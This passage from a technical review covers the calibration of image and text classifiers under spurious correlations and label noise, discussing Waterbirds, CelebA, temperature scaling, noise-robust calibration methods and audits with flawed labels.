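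Under suppression, a model that was calibrated before the shift becomes overconfident if $\tau$ is below 1, and a temperature of $1/\tau$ corrects it exactly. For example, if a two-class classifier uses only the background and the background's reliability falls from 95% to 70%, the correct logit difference falls from 2.94 to 0.85, so a temperature of about 3.5 restores calibration. With an anticorrelated feature and two classes, accuracy is below one half and no positive temperature works. An uninformative background is the borderline case between suppression and anticorrelation, with $\tau$ equal to zero. A model whose logits are all zero gives every class the same probability, which is calibrated if the classes are equally common but useless for telling them apart.

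Real networks fit the first definition poorly. The network that Su and colleagues tested stayed confident on the unseen subclasses of Living17, so its logits were far from zero. An image from an unseen subclass, such as an unfamiliar kind of bear, evidently activates some other learned feature.

Kumar and colleagues adjusted their models on in-distribution data with a variant of temperature scaling, then measured calibration on both in-distribution and shifted data. The standard models' ECE was 1.6% on in-distribution data and 11.3% on shifted data, while the robust models' ECE rose from 2.3% to 6.8%. Avoiding spurious features seems to reduce the problem without removing it. On some shifted data, the standard model was more confident than the robust one even though it was less accurate. This matters for the paper's main proposal, which is to average the two models.

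### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets with different kinds of test sets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that the test set has 642 waterbirds on land and 2,255 landbirds on water.

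The Waterbirds test set thus corresponds to the row of the table in which the background indicates the correct class half of the time. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They warn that in practice a validation set would usually be as skewed as the training set. Fitting a temperature on the official validation set uses data from the shifted population, which a developer would rarely have.

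In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The official test set is similarly skewed, with 180 blond men among 19,962 pictures, according to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025). Some of CelebA's labels are also wrong (*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, 2023).

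When Sagawa and colleagues trained 50-layer networks in the standard way, average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds average weights the groups by their shares of the training set. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give test accuracies for all four Waterbirds groups:

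| Group | Accuracy | Smallest possible calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.0% | none |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.3% | none |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.0% | none |
| Landbirds on water | 35.7% | +14.3 points |

The last column applies the two-class floor. No temperature could have calibrated this network on landbirds over water, or the CelebA network on its worst group, where the gap must be at least 8.9 points.

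Classifiers rely more on the background as its correlation with the label gets stronger. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.4% when the background matched the label in 70% of training pictures to 71.3% at 95% and 30.3% at 100%. The decline may be gradual because real birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, whereas the two-cue classifier would switch abruptly from the shape to the background. Label noise can act like a stronger correlation if it makes the recorded labels of minority examples match the misleading cue.

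Real networks also differ from the two-cue classifier on training data. The classifier gets every conflicting example wrong even in training, but the standard networks of Sagawa and colleagues were at least 99.9% accurate on every training group. They had memorised the minority examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same pattern, with often perfect training accuracy on minority groups but consistently poor results on new data.

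Memorised predictions are fragile. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a fully trained network and found that predictions flipped far more often for minority examples than for the rest. Giving the flipped examples more weight in a second round of training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. A network's confidence on its training examples doesn't reveal this fragility, so measuring how badly calibrated it is requires held-out minority examples.

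### High confidence inside the minority group

An average gap does not show whether a minority group's errors come with high or low confidence. Jones and colleagues examined this on five datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They let each classifier abstain when its confidence was below a threshold. As they raised the threshold, average accuracy improved on all five datasets but fell on the worst group in CelebA, so the network's more confident predictions for that group were more likely to be wrong.

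Results on the other datasets were mixed or showed a small benefit. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" misleadingly signal a contradiction, abstaining on half of all inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Across the datasets, the worst groups had disproportionately many high-confidence errors.

This is worse than in the two-cue example, where high-confidence predictions remain more accurate than low-confidence ones even after the background becomes uninformative. In that example, the background cue has only one strength. If its strength varies, the most typical backgrounds produce both the highest confidence and the most errors in the minority group, which could reverse the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

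More elaborate measures of uncertainty can fail in the same way. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes chosen to contain the right one with a stated probability. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) set that probability to 90% on Waterbirds and used one threshold for all groups. In one of their settings, the sets contained the right class for 89% of all test images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

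Confidence can still be informative when it is badly calibrated. In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) started with several classifiers, only some of which relied on shortcuts. They temperature-scaled each one, sorted the unlabelled test inputs into clusters of about 50, and used the classifier with the highest average confidence in each cluster. On four datasets with spurious correlations, this brought accuracy 2% to 5% closer to the best achievable across subgroups than using a single classifier or combining the classifiers in other ways. The method works as long as the better classifier is the more confident one in each cluster, but Kumar and colleagues found shifts where it is not.

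### Calibration error in the *Change is Hard* benchmark

Yang and colleagues measured ECE for 20 training methods in 2023. Two of them are useful to compare with standard training. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels and doesn't need to know the groups. All figures are percentages:

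| Method | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds ECE | CelebA accuracy | CelebA worst group | CelebA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.1 | 69.1 | 12.9 | 95.1 | 62.6 | 3.3 |
| GroupDRO | 88.8 | 78.6 | 9.1 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 8.0 |
| Mixup | 89.5 | 78.2 | 7.0 | 95.4 | 57.8 | 2.5 |

These results are for the most favourable setting, in which the group labels were known and the researchers selected models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. Each figure is an average of three runs. GroupDRO's ECE on Waterbirds varied by 2.2 points across runs, enough that its ranking relative to Mixup there may be due to chance.

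The Waterbirds ECE covers all the test pictures, in which the background is uninformative, so it doesn't measure calibration on data like the training set. The standard model's accuracy of 84.1% is consistent with this difference between test and training data, since Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% by weighting the groups as in training.

GroupDRO and Mixup may have lower ECE than standard training on Waterbirds mostly because they classify more images correctly, rather than because they are less confident. A model's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Assuming this holds for all three methods, mean confidence was 97.0% for standard training, 97.9% for GroupDRO and 96.5% for Mixup.

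On CelebA, GroupDRO has by far the best worst-group accuracy of the three methods but also the highest ECE. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the test set, so even a 40-point calibration gap on them would add less than 0.4 points to the overall ECE, and the ranking mostly reflects the other groups. GroupDRO gives rare groups extra weight in training, so its probabilities may suit a population with a higher proportion of blond men than the test set. Consistent with this, the lowest precision for either class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct) was 61.5% with GroupDRO and 76.4% with standard training.

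Yang and colleagues report one ECE per dataset and none per group, so their results can't show which method is best calibrated on blond men or on waterbirds over land. Overall ECE is also an unreliable guide to worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a method that puts less weight on easy examples had an ECE of 6.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 71.6%. Another method retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data. It had almost the same ECE, 7.1%, but a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%.

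The main results also come from older 50-layer networks. For a vision transformer with standard training, pretraining on a much larger dataset than usual raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.2% to 82.7%. Better pretraining can therefore considerably reduce reliance on the background, though the comparison did not include ECE.

### When calibration rules out spurious features

The two-cue classifier is calibrated in one population, but calibration in several populations at once is a much stricter requirement. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

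The two-cue classifier fails this test. Suppose the background indicates the correct class 95% of the time in one domain (source of data) and 85% of the time in another. When the cues disagree, the classifier's confidence is 0.826 in both domains, but its predictions are right 83% of the time in the first and only 59% in the second. A classifier that uses only the shape passes. One that always gives both classes a probability of one half also passes, so calibration across domains must be combined with an accuracy requirement.

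Wald and colleagues study a linear classifier with two classes. Within each class, $d$ spurious features change distribution from domain to domain, while the other features keep the same distribution. All features follow normal distributions, and the class frequencies are the same in every domain. They prove that if the classifier is calibrated in more than $2d$ domains that differ enough from one another, its weights on all the spurious features must be zero. It is then also calibrated in every other domain of this kind.

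The reason is visible in the classifier's score $t$, the weighted sum of the features. In domain $i$, let $m_i$ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes and $v_i$ the variance of the score within each class. With the features centred as in the theorem, the true log-odds of the first class at score $t$ are

$$\frac{m_i}{v_i}\,t + \text{constant},$$

where the constant depends only on the class frequencies. The classifier assigns the same probability to a given score in every domain, so it can be calibrated everywhere only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same everywhere. Weight on a spurious feature makes both $m_i$ and $v_i$ depend on the domain. With a few domains, the changes might happen to balance. Each further domain adds another equation that the weights must satisfy, and with enough sufficiently different domains, only zero weights on the spurious features satisfy them all.

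Domains are "sufficiently different" if they are in general position. This means that for every nonzero $x$, the vectors $\Sigma_i x + \mu_i$ with a 1 appended span all $d+1$ dimensions, where $\mu_i$ is the difference between the class means of the spurious features in domain $i$ and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of those features. Domains chosen at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, but hospitals that share equipment and procedures may come close to violating it. A second theorem covers linear regression with causal features, whose distribution may also change between domains.

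Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Their features are not normally distributed, and a standard 50-layer network passes 2,048 of them to its last layer. If half of those were spurious, the theorem would require more than 2,048 domains. The theorem also assumes exact calibration in unlimited data, whereas real tests have sampling error. Wald and colleagues therefore present the theory as a motivation for using the method on deep networks, not as a justification.

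Their experiments nevertheless suggest that the connection extends beyond linear models. They trained 300 models on coloured images of handwritten digits, in which the link between colour and digit reverses at test time. Models that were better calibrated in the training domains were usually more accurate on the reversed data (the correlation between average training-domain ECE and accuracy was −0.92).

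They also fine-tuned deep networks with a penalty on calibration error in each training domain. Among standard networks, those that classify land use from satellite images rose from 32.6% to 44.2% accuracy in the worst unseen region. Those that detect tumours rose from 66.7% to 75.8% at an unseen hospital, though the accuracy of the original tumour networks varied by 14 points between runs. These accuracy gains don't establish that confidence was reliable in the new places.

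## Label noise in training, calibration and test data

Measuring calibration requires knowing which predictions are correct, but recorded labels are sometimes wrong. In medical imaging, as Penso notes, physicians disagree about ambiguous scans, and software that extracts labels from written reports makes mistakes.

The effect of label noise depends on which dataset contains it. Wrong labels in the training set change what the network learns. In the calibration set, they change the correction that developers apply to the network's confidence. In the test set, they don't affect the network but change its measured calibration, so a well-calibrated model can appear poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

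### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is uniform if every label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$ classes. Some studies instead replace a fraction $e$ of the labels with classes drawn at random from all $K$, including the true one. With two classes, a noise level of 20% then makes only 10% of the labels wrong, so noise levels from different papers aren't always comparable.

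Noise is class-dependent if the error rate varies with the true class. For example, annotators may miss many tumours but rarely report one that isn't there. A matrix $P$ describes this kind of noise, where $P(i,j)$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ is labelled $j$. Error rates can also differ between subgroups of the same class.

Input-dependent label noise varies from one example to the next, perhaps because some pictures are blurry. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) developed a training method for such noise in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*. Their controlled experiments used simpler, class-dependent noise. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they left the labels of four classes intact and flipped 10% to 60% of the labels in each of the other six.

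In all these cases, each example has one true label, but the recorded label may be wrong. Annotators can also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, and two careful readers may then classify it differently without either making a mistake.

### Measured accuracy under uniform noise

Suppose a network has true accuracy $a$ and the noise is uniform. Its prediction can match the recorded label in two ways. Either the prediction is right and the label is intact, or the prediction is wrong and the label has changed to the same wrong class. The measured accuracy is therefore

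$$\tilde a = a(1-e) + (1-a)\frac{e}{K-1}.$$

With $a = 0.90$, $e = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, this gives 0.720 + 0.002 = 0.722. A calibrator that matches confidence to these labels lowers confidence to about 0.72, which leaves the network about 18 points underconfident.

Rearranging the formula shows how the noise acts at every level of accuracy:

$$\tilde a - \frac{1}{K} = \left(1 - \frac{Ke}{K-1}\right)\left(a - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

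Label noise shrinks the distance between measured accuracy and chance by a fixed factor, here 0.78. Measured accuracy therefore falls most for the most accurate predictions and rises for predictions whose true accuracy is below chance. For example, in a two-class task with 20% noise, a minority group with a true accuracy of 0.30 has a measured accuracy of 0.38.

If $e$ is known, solving for $a$ recovers the true accuracy:

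$$a = \frac{\tilde a - e/(K-1)}{1 - e - e/(K-1)}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.722 − 0.022)/0.778 = 0.90. The division also magnifies sampling error. With two classes and 40% noise, the denominator is only 0.2, so a 2-point error in the measured accuracy becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

The formula requires that, among examples with the same true label, the recorded label is independent of the network's prediction. This condition fails when annotators and the network make the same mistakes. Suppose again that the network is right 90% of the time, but that the recorded label matches its prediction on every example, including the 10% it gets wrong. Measured accuracy is then 100%, and a calibrator would raise confidence when it should not. Such shared mistakes could happen if a background misleads both the annotators and the network, or if another network trained on similar data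 supplied the labels.

### Temperature scaling with noisy calibration labels

Penso tested the effect on 50-layer networks trained with clean labels. He replaced 20% of the calibration labels at random, fitted a temperature, and measured adaptive ECE (ECE with equal-mass bins) on clean test data. ChestX-ray14 contains chest X-rays, HAM10000 skin lesions and PathMNIST tissue samples. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the fall in measured accuracy that the formula predicts:

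| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, no scaling | ECE, clean calibration labels | ECE, noisy calibration labels | Predicted fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 65.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| HAM10000 | 91.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| PathMNIST | 86.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |

In all three cases, scaling with noisy labels was worse than no scaling. The error after scaling was close to the predicted fall in accuracy on two datasets and about four points below it on PathMNIST. The wrong labels made the networks look more overconfident than they were, and the fitted temperature rose roughly in line with the noise level.

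Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger (2024) proposed noise-robust temperature scaling in *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System*. The method sorts the calibration examples into equal-sized bins by confidence and measures each bin's accuracy against the noisy labels. It then uses the inverted formula to estimate the bin's true accuracy, limits the estimate to between 0 and 1, and selects the temperature that brings average confidence closest to the estimates. The method doesn't need to identify which labels are wrong, because it uses only the average effect of the noise in each bin.

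For class-dependent noise, the method uses a table $\tilde M$ for each bin, where $\tilde M(r,s)$ is the share of the bin's examples with prediction $r$ and recorded label $s$. Let $M$ be the same table for the true labels. If the recorded label depends only on the true one, then $\tilde M = MP$, and the bin's true accuracy is the sum of the diagonal of $M = \tilde M P^{-1}$.

When Penso gave the method the correct noise level, it reduced adaptive ECE to 1.5% on ChestX-ray14, 3.0% on HAM10000 and 2.4% on PathMNIST, which is about as good as scaling with clean labels. Small errors in the assumed level did little harm. On PathMNIST, a wide range of assumed levels around the true 20% gave much better results than ignoring the noise.

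But developers rarely know the noise matrix. In a second experiment, Penso put the same noise in the training and calibration sets and estimated the matrix during training. At 20% noise, ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels gave an adaptive ECE of 12.3% on PathMNIST and 19.1% on HAM10000. The method reduced these to 2.6% and 6.5%.

On the harder ChestX-ray14 dataset, at 5% noise, the estimated matrix gave an adaptive ECE of 12.8%, worse than the 5.9% from ignoring the noise and the 4.3% from using the true matrix. Penso attributes the failure to class imbalance, since more than 60% of the images belong to one class, "no finding", and he knows of no reliable way to estimate the matrix when some classes are much rarer than others. This is a serious limitation for data with small minority groups.

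### Using several labels for each example

If several people label each example, their pattern of agreement gives information about their error rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this information to calibrate two-class models without clean labels.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an annotator answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and $\beta$ the probability of "yes" when the truth is "yes". The method replaces the annotator's answer $A$, which is 0 or 1, with the corrected label

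$$U = \frac{A - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a "yes" becomes 1.29 and a "no" becomes −0.14. These values average to the true label, although they aren't probabilities. For a true "yes" the average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and for a true "no" it is 0. A calibrator can therefore use the corrected labels in place of the true ones.

Three annotators are enough to estimate the error rates if each is better than guessing and their errors are independent among examples with the same true label. Annotators then agree more often than chance only because their labels all depend on the true label, so the agreement rates determine how reliable each annotator is. With two annotators, the method also needs two groups of examples with different shares of true "yes" cases. Splitting the examples at some predicted probability can produce these groups. One annotator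 is generally not enough. The error rates must also be the same at every predicted probability, so the method does not apply if annotators make more errors on examples where the model is uncertain.

Hanada and Futami simulated two to four annotators on four tabular datasets, with base models ranging from decision trees to small neural networks. Fitting a temperature to the averaged annotations increased ECE on all four datasets. On census income data, for example, ECE rose from 6.6% to 12.2%, whereas with corrected labels it fell to 3.0%.

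Correcting the labels did not always make temperature scaling work. On a survey of medical spending, ECE was 10.7% without scaling and 12.1% with a temperature fitted to corrected labels. A more flexible method, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with the average corrected label, reduced ECE to 2.4%. The corrected labels were evidently good enough for calibration, but no single temperature fitted to them could calibrate these models.

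### Calibrating without a noise rate

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, try to do without any estimate of the noise. For each calibration example, their method computes the loss $\ell$, the NLL of the recorded label. It then assigns the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\ell - m)/(1.4826\,s)}},$$

where $e$ here is the base of the natural logarithm, $m$ is the median loss and $s$ is the median absolute deviation from it. Weights below 0.05 are raised to 0.05. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.5, while a label that strongly contradicts the model counts for little. The method finally fits an increasing function from the model's probabilities to the weighted labels, a technique called isotonic regression.

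The tests used random forests on nine two-class tabular tasks, with noise in both the training and the calibration labels. ECE on clean test data was as follows:

| Noise level | No calibration | Unweighted isotonic regression | LWCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

At 40% noise, LWCAL did more harm than good. It was also less effective when the noise mostly turned positive labels into negative ones, reducing ECE from 0.185 to 0.146, compared with 0.191 to 0.080 when both classes had the same error rate. A second version moves back towards the original probabilities once more than 29% of the labels contradict the model's predictions.

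The LWCAL experiments did not include neural networks. Caution is especially warranted with networks that rely on spurious correlations, because LWCAL treats a strong contradiction between the model and a label as evidence against the label. If a network confidently classifies landbirds pictured over water as waterbirds, LWCAL would discount the correct labels of those pictures. In the random-forest tests, LWCAL reduced average ECE on the rarer class but widened the ECE gap between the classes.

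### When the test labels are wrong

In the ten-class example with 20% noise, a perfectly calibrated network with confidence 0.90 appears 18 points overconfident on a noisy test set, while a network with the same accuracy but confidence 0.72 appears perfectly calibrated. If the calibration and test sets contain the same kind of noise, a calibrator fitted on one will therefore appear to work on the other even though it has made the network's calibration worse.

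Hanada and Futami found this with real human errors. They used CIFAR-10N, in which three people labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Calibrating a network to the average human answer reduced its ECE from 2.8% to 0.5% measured against those answers, but raised it against the original CIFAR-10 labels. Calibrating with corrected labels reduced ECE against the original labels but raised it against the human answers.

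Noise in test labels also affects comparisons between training methods. Collier and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test labels in the same way as the training labels before measuring ECE. On average, 21% of the test labels were wrong. Their own method had an ECE of 0.042. Co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other that seem to have clean labels, had an ECE of 0.220, although both methods were about 86% accurate on clean labels. If co-teaching was about equally accurate in every class, it would have had an ECE of roughly 0.18 even with perfect calibration against the true labels. Most of its apparent overconfidence could therefore come from the noise in the test labels.

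The methods that correct for label noise in calibration sets can also correct measurements of calibration error. In simulations with 8,000 examples and three annotators, Hanada and Futami's corrected estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) differed from the true value by an average of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on how miscalibrated the model was.

### When annotators disagree

Developers often combine several annotations by majority vote. This removes many careless errors, but it also hides real ambiguity. Suppose 70% of experts would call a certain kind of skin lesion benign and 30% malignant. The majority label is always "benign", so a network that predicts "benign" is always right by this standard. Temperature scaling then pushes its confidence towards 1, even though a randomly chosen expert would agree with it only 70% of the time.

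Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show under simplifying assumptions that fitting the temperature to majority labels biases it downwards. They fitted temperatures on CIFAR-10H, in which about 51 people labelled each of 10,000 pictures. For a 50-layer network, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of answers. They then drew a random person's answer for each test picture and computed ECE against these answers, which gave 4.3% with the first temperature and 1.5% with the second.

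Using one randomly chosen answer per calibration picture gave a temperature of 3.17, almost the same as using the full distribution of answers, and the same ECE. This happens because the expected loss on a random answer equals the loss against the full distribution. A developer with only one annotation per example therefore loses little, and one with several should avoid replacing them with a vote if the disagreement is real.

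The bias was larger for language. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Temperature scaling of RoBERTa-Large, a language model, left an ECE of 10.6% using majority labels and 3.2% using the full distribution of judgements. Tao and colleagues also tried a method that needs only majority labels. It spreads a share of each label evenly over all the classes, and that share is one minus the network's average confidence in the majority label. The method left an ECE of 4.2% on the same task.

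*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the full label distribution. The full distribution required a higher temperature in all nine settings, about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for language. The language figures probably overstate the effect of majority voting, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples. In five of the six language settings, the higher temperature also improved ECE against majority labels, which suggests that the ChaosNLI examples were harder than those used to fit the lower temperature. Tao and colleagues used the same examples for both temperatures, so their comparison avoids this problem.

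Whether the higher temperature is better depends on what the disagreement means. If the 30% who answered differently made mistakes, the majority label is the right target, and matching individual answers leaves the network underconfident, just as other label noise does. If a biopsy can later settle whether a lesion is malignant, confidence should predict the biopsy result, not the majority vote or a random physician's opinion. The full distribution of answers is the right target when no such answer exists, as with many sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. CIFAR-10H is less clear, since a blurry picture of a cat has a correct label even if people disagree about it.

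### What training noise does to confidence

Noise in the training labels can make a network either underconfident or overconfident. Suppose every input clearly belongs to one class and 20% of the training labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. A network that learns how often each label occurs for a given kind of input assigns the true class a probability of 0.8. It predicts the true class every time, so it is underconfident by 20 percentage points.

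By contrast, a network that memorises its training labels can become overconfident. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses an idealised training set that contains every possible input exactly once, each with one noisy label. A network that fits this set perfectly has confidence 1 everywhere, so its ECE equals one minus its accuracy. With 20% noise, it is 20 points overconfident. The same result holds for a common training method that passes the network's predictions through the noise matrix before comparing them with the labels, so even a correct matrix doesn't prevent overconfidence once the network has memorised the labels. Real test inputs are not in the training set, so real networks should fall between this extreme and that of a network that doesn't memorise its labels.

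Deep networks can fit training sets in which a substantial fraction of the labels is random, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. They do not memorise these labels immediately, however. In an experiment in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), a 34-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. It first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures and only later reproduced their wrong labels. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) counts an example as memorised when most of the network's recent predictions for it match the given label.

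This order suggests stopping training early. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that the later layers of a network are much more sensitive to wrong labels than the earlier ones, so a single stopping point suits neither. They improved accuracy by training the earlier layers for longer and the later layers for less time.

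Early stopping does not always help. In experiments on telling cats from dogs with randomised labels, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found that some deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had completely memorised the random labels. In another experiment, five kinds of network memorised the labels while their test error stayed close to its minimum and their training loss kept falling. These studies of early stopping concern accuracy, but Guo and colleagues linked the same pattern of falling training loss and flat test error to growing overconfidence. The best time to stop for accuracy may therefore be too late for calibration.

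In his second experiment, Penso also fitted temperatures on clean labels, which allows a comparison between training noise and calibration noise. He trained the networks with a method designed for noisy labels. With temperatures fitted on clean labels, raising the training noise from zero to 20% changed adaptive ECE by at most about one percentage point on each of four datasets. When the calibration labels had the same noise, adaptive ECE was between 10% and 19%. With this training method, noise in the calibration labels mattered far more than noise in the training labels, and temperature scaling with clean labels still worked well.

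A manuscript with the opposite conclusion, that temperature scaling helps little under label noise, should carry little weight. An AI system wrote it and two other manuscripts. Yamada, Lange and colleagues, who describe all three in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), judged none of them good enough for a main machine learning conference and list faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

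When the same noise affects training and calibration labels, ECE can stay almost the same while the calibration gap changes a lot. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on labels with different amounts of added noise and fitted its temperatures on part of the same corrupted data. With no added noise, the calibration gap was +6.6 points and the ECE was 7.0%. With 10% uniform noise, the ECE fell slightly to 6.4%, but the gap changed to −4.6 points. At 20% and 40% noise, the gap was −12.3 and −24.3 points. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the training and calibration labels. Penso's comparison suggests that the calibration labels are the more likely cause.

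## Label noise concentrated in one subgroup

Labels can be much less accurate for one subgroup than for the rest. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can happen in medical imaging. A poor scanner may hide lesions, a less experienced radiologist may read the scans of one community, or a language model may extract labels badly from reports in another language. The original judgement may also be biased. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) cites evidence that women and people with low incomes often receive less accurate diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses.

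Annotation software can also be less accurate for one group. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared tumour outlines drawn by software with those drawn by radiologists on breast scans of about 1,500 patients. The software's outlines closely matched the radiologists' about 70% as often for patients aged 40 or under as for patients aged 55 or over.

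Label errors often go in one direction. According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the most common kind in medical images is an outline that is systematically too large or too small. The equivalent in classification is class-dependent noise within one group, for example when doctors miss many illnesses in that group.

### Why an overall noise rate misses it

If subgroup $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the data and a fraction $e_g$ of its labels are wrong, the overall noise rate is $\sum_g w_g e_g$. A minority with 30% of its labels wrong adds only 6 percentage points to this rate if it makes up 20% of the data, and 0.3 points if it makes up 1%.

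The methods for noisy calibration labels in the previous section can miscorrect here even when they use the correct overall noise rate. Penso's correction for uniform noise applies the same rate in every confidence bin. If the minority supplies half of the examples in a low-confidence bin and 5% of those in the top bin, the actual noise rates are 15% and 1.5%. A correction based on 6% is then too small in the low-confidence bin and too large in the top bin.

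Using several annotators doesn't necessarily help. Hanada and Futami's method assumes that annotators err independently among examples with the same true label. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of the examples, and two annotators each mislabel 30% of it, independently of each other, but label everything else correctly. They are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3² = 1.8% of all examples, five times the 0.36% that independent errors at an overall rate of 6% would produce. This extra agreement would tend to make the method overestimate the annotators' accuracy.

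### A worked example

Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time in both the majority and the minority. The minority makes up 20% of the calibration set, and 30% of the minority's labels are flipped at random, while the majority's labels are all correct. Measured accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the minority and 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.852 on the whole set.

A developer can match confidence to the pooled figure or calibrate each group separately. For simplicity, every prediction within a group has the same confidence:

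| | Pooled calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the majority | 0.852 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the minority | 0.852 | 0.66 |
| True calibration gap, majority | −4.8 points | 0 |
| True calibration gap, minority | −4.8 points | −24 points |
| Minority gap measured on the noisy labels | +19.2 points | 0 |

Pooled calibration leaves both groups about 5 points underconfident. An audit that uses the same noisy labels would instead show the model to be 19 points overconfident in the minority. If the developer then calibrates the minority separately, the audit will no longer show this overconfidence, although the model will now be 24 points underconfident in the minority.

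Against the true labels, the overall ECE is 0.048 in both cases, because separate calibration moves the whole error into the minority. If subpopulation shift increases the minority to half of the population, the pooled model is still 4.8 points underconfident overall, but the separately calibrated one is underconfident by 12 points.

More data with the same noise only makes the false finding look more certain. The measured accuracy would be the same if the minority's labels were correct and the model's true accuracy on that group were 0.66, and in that case separate calibration would be the right response. Correct labels for a random sample of the minority can distinguish the two cases. With 100 such labels and a true accuracy of 0.90, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is only 3 percentage points.

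Noise in one direction has a different effect. Suppose half of the minority is ill, the classifier is right for 90% of both ill and healthy people, and 30% of the ill are labelled "healthy". Predictions of "ill" then appear to be right 63% of the time and predictions of "healthy" 93% of the time, although both are right 90% of the time. Calibrating to these labels makes the model very underconfident when it predicts illness and slightly overconfident when it predicts health.

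### Audits with flawed labels

Parikh and colleagues observed a false disparity of this kind in tumour outlining, rather than in calibration. They trained a model on radiologists' outlines and scored it by Dice, a measure of overlap between 0 and 1. The model scored 0.040 lower on the youngest patients than on the oldest when compared with the radiologists' outlines, and 0.056 lower when compared with the software's, so the flawed labels exaggerated the gap by 40%. Training a model on the software's outlines instead widened the true gap to 0.066. With 349 patients per group, each gap has a standard error of about 0.016, so these increases are rough estimates.

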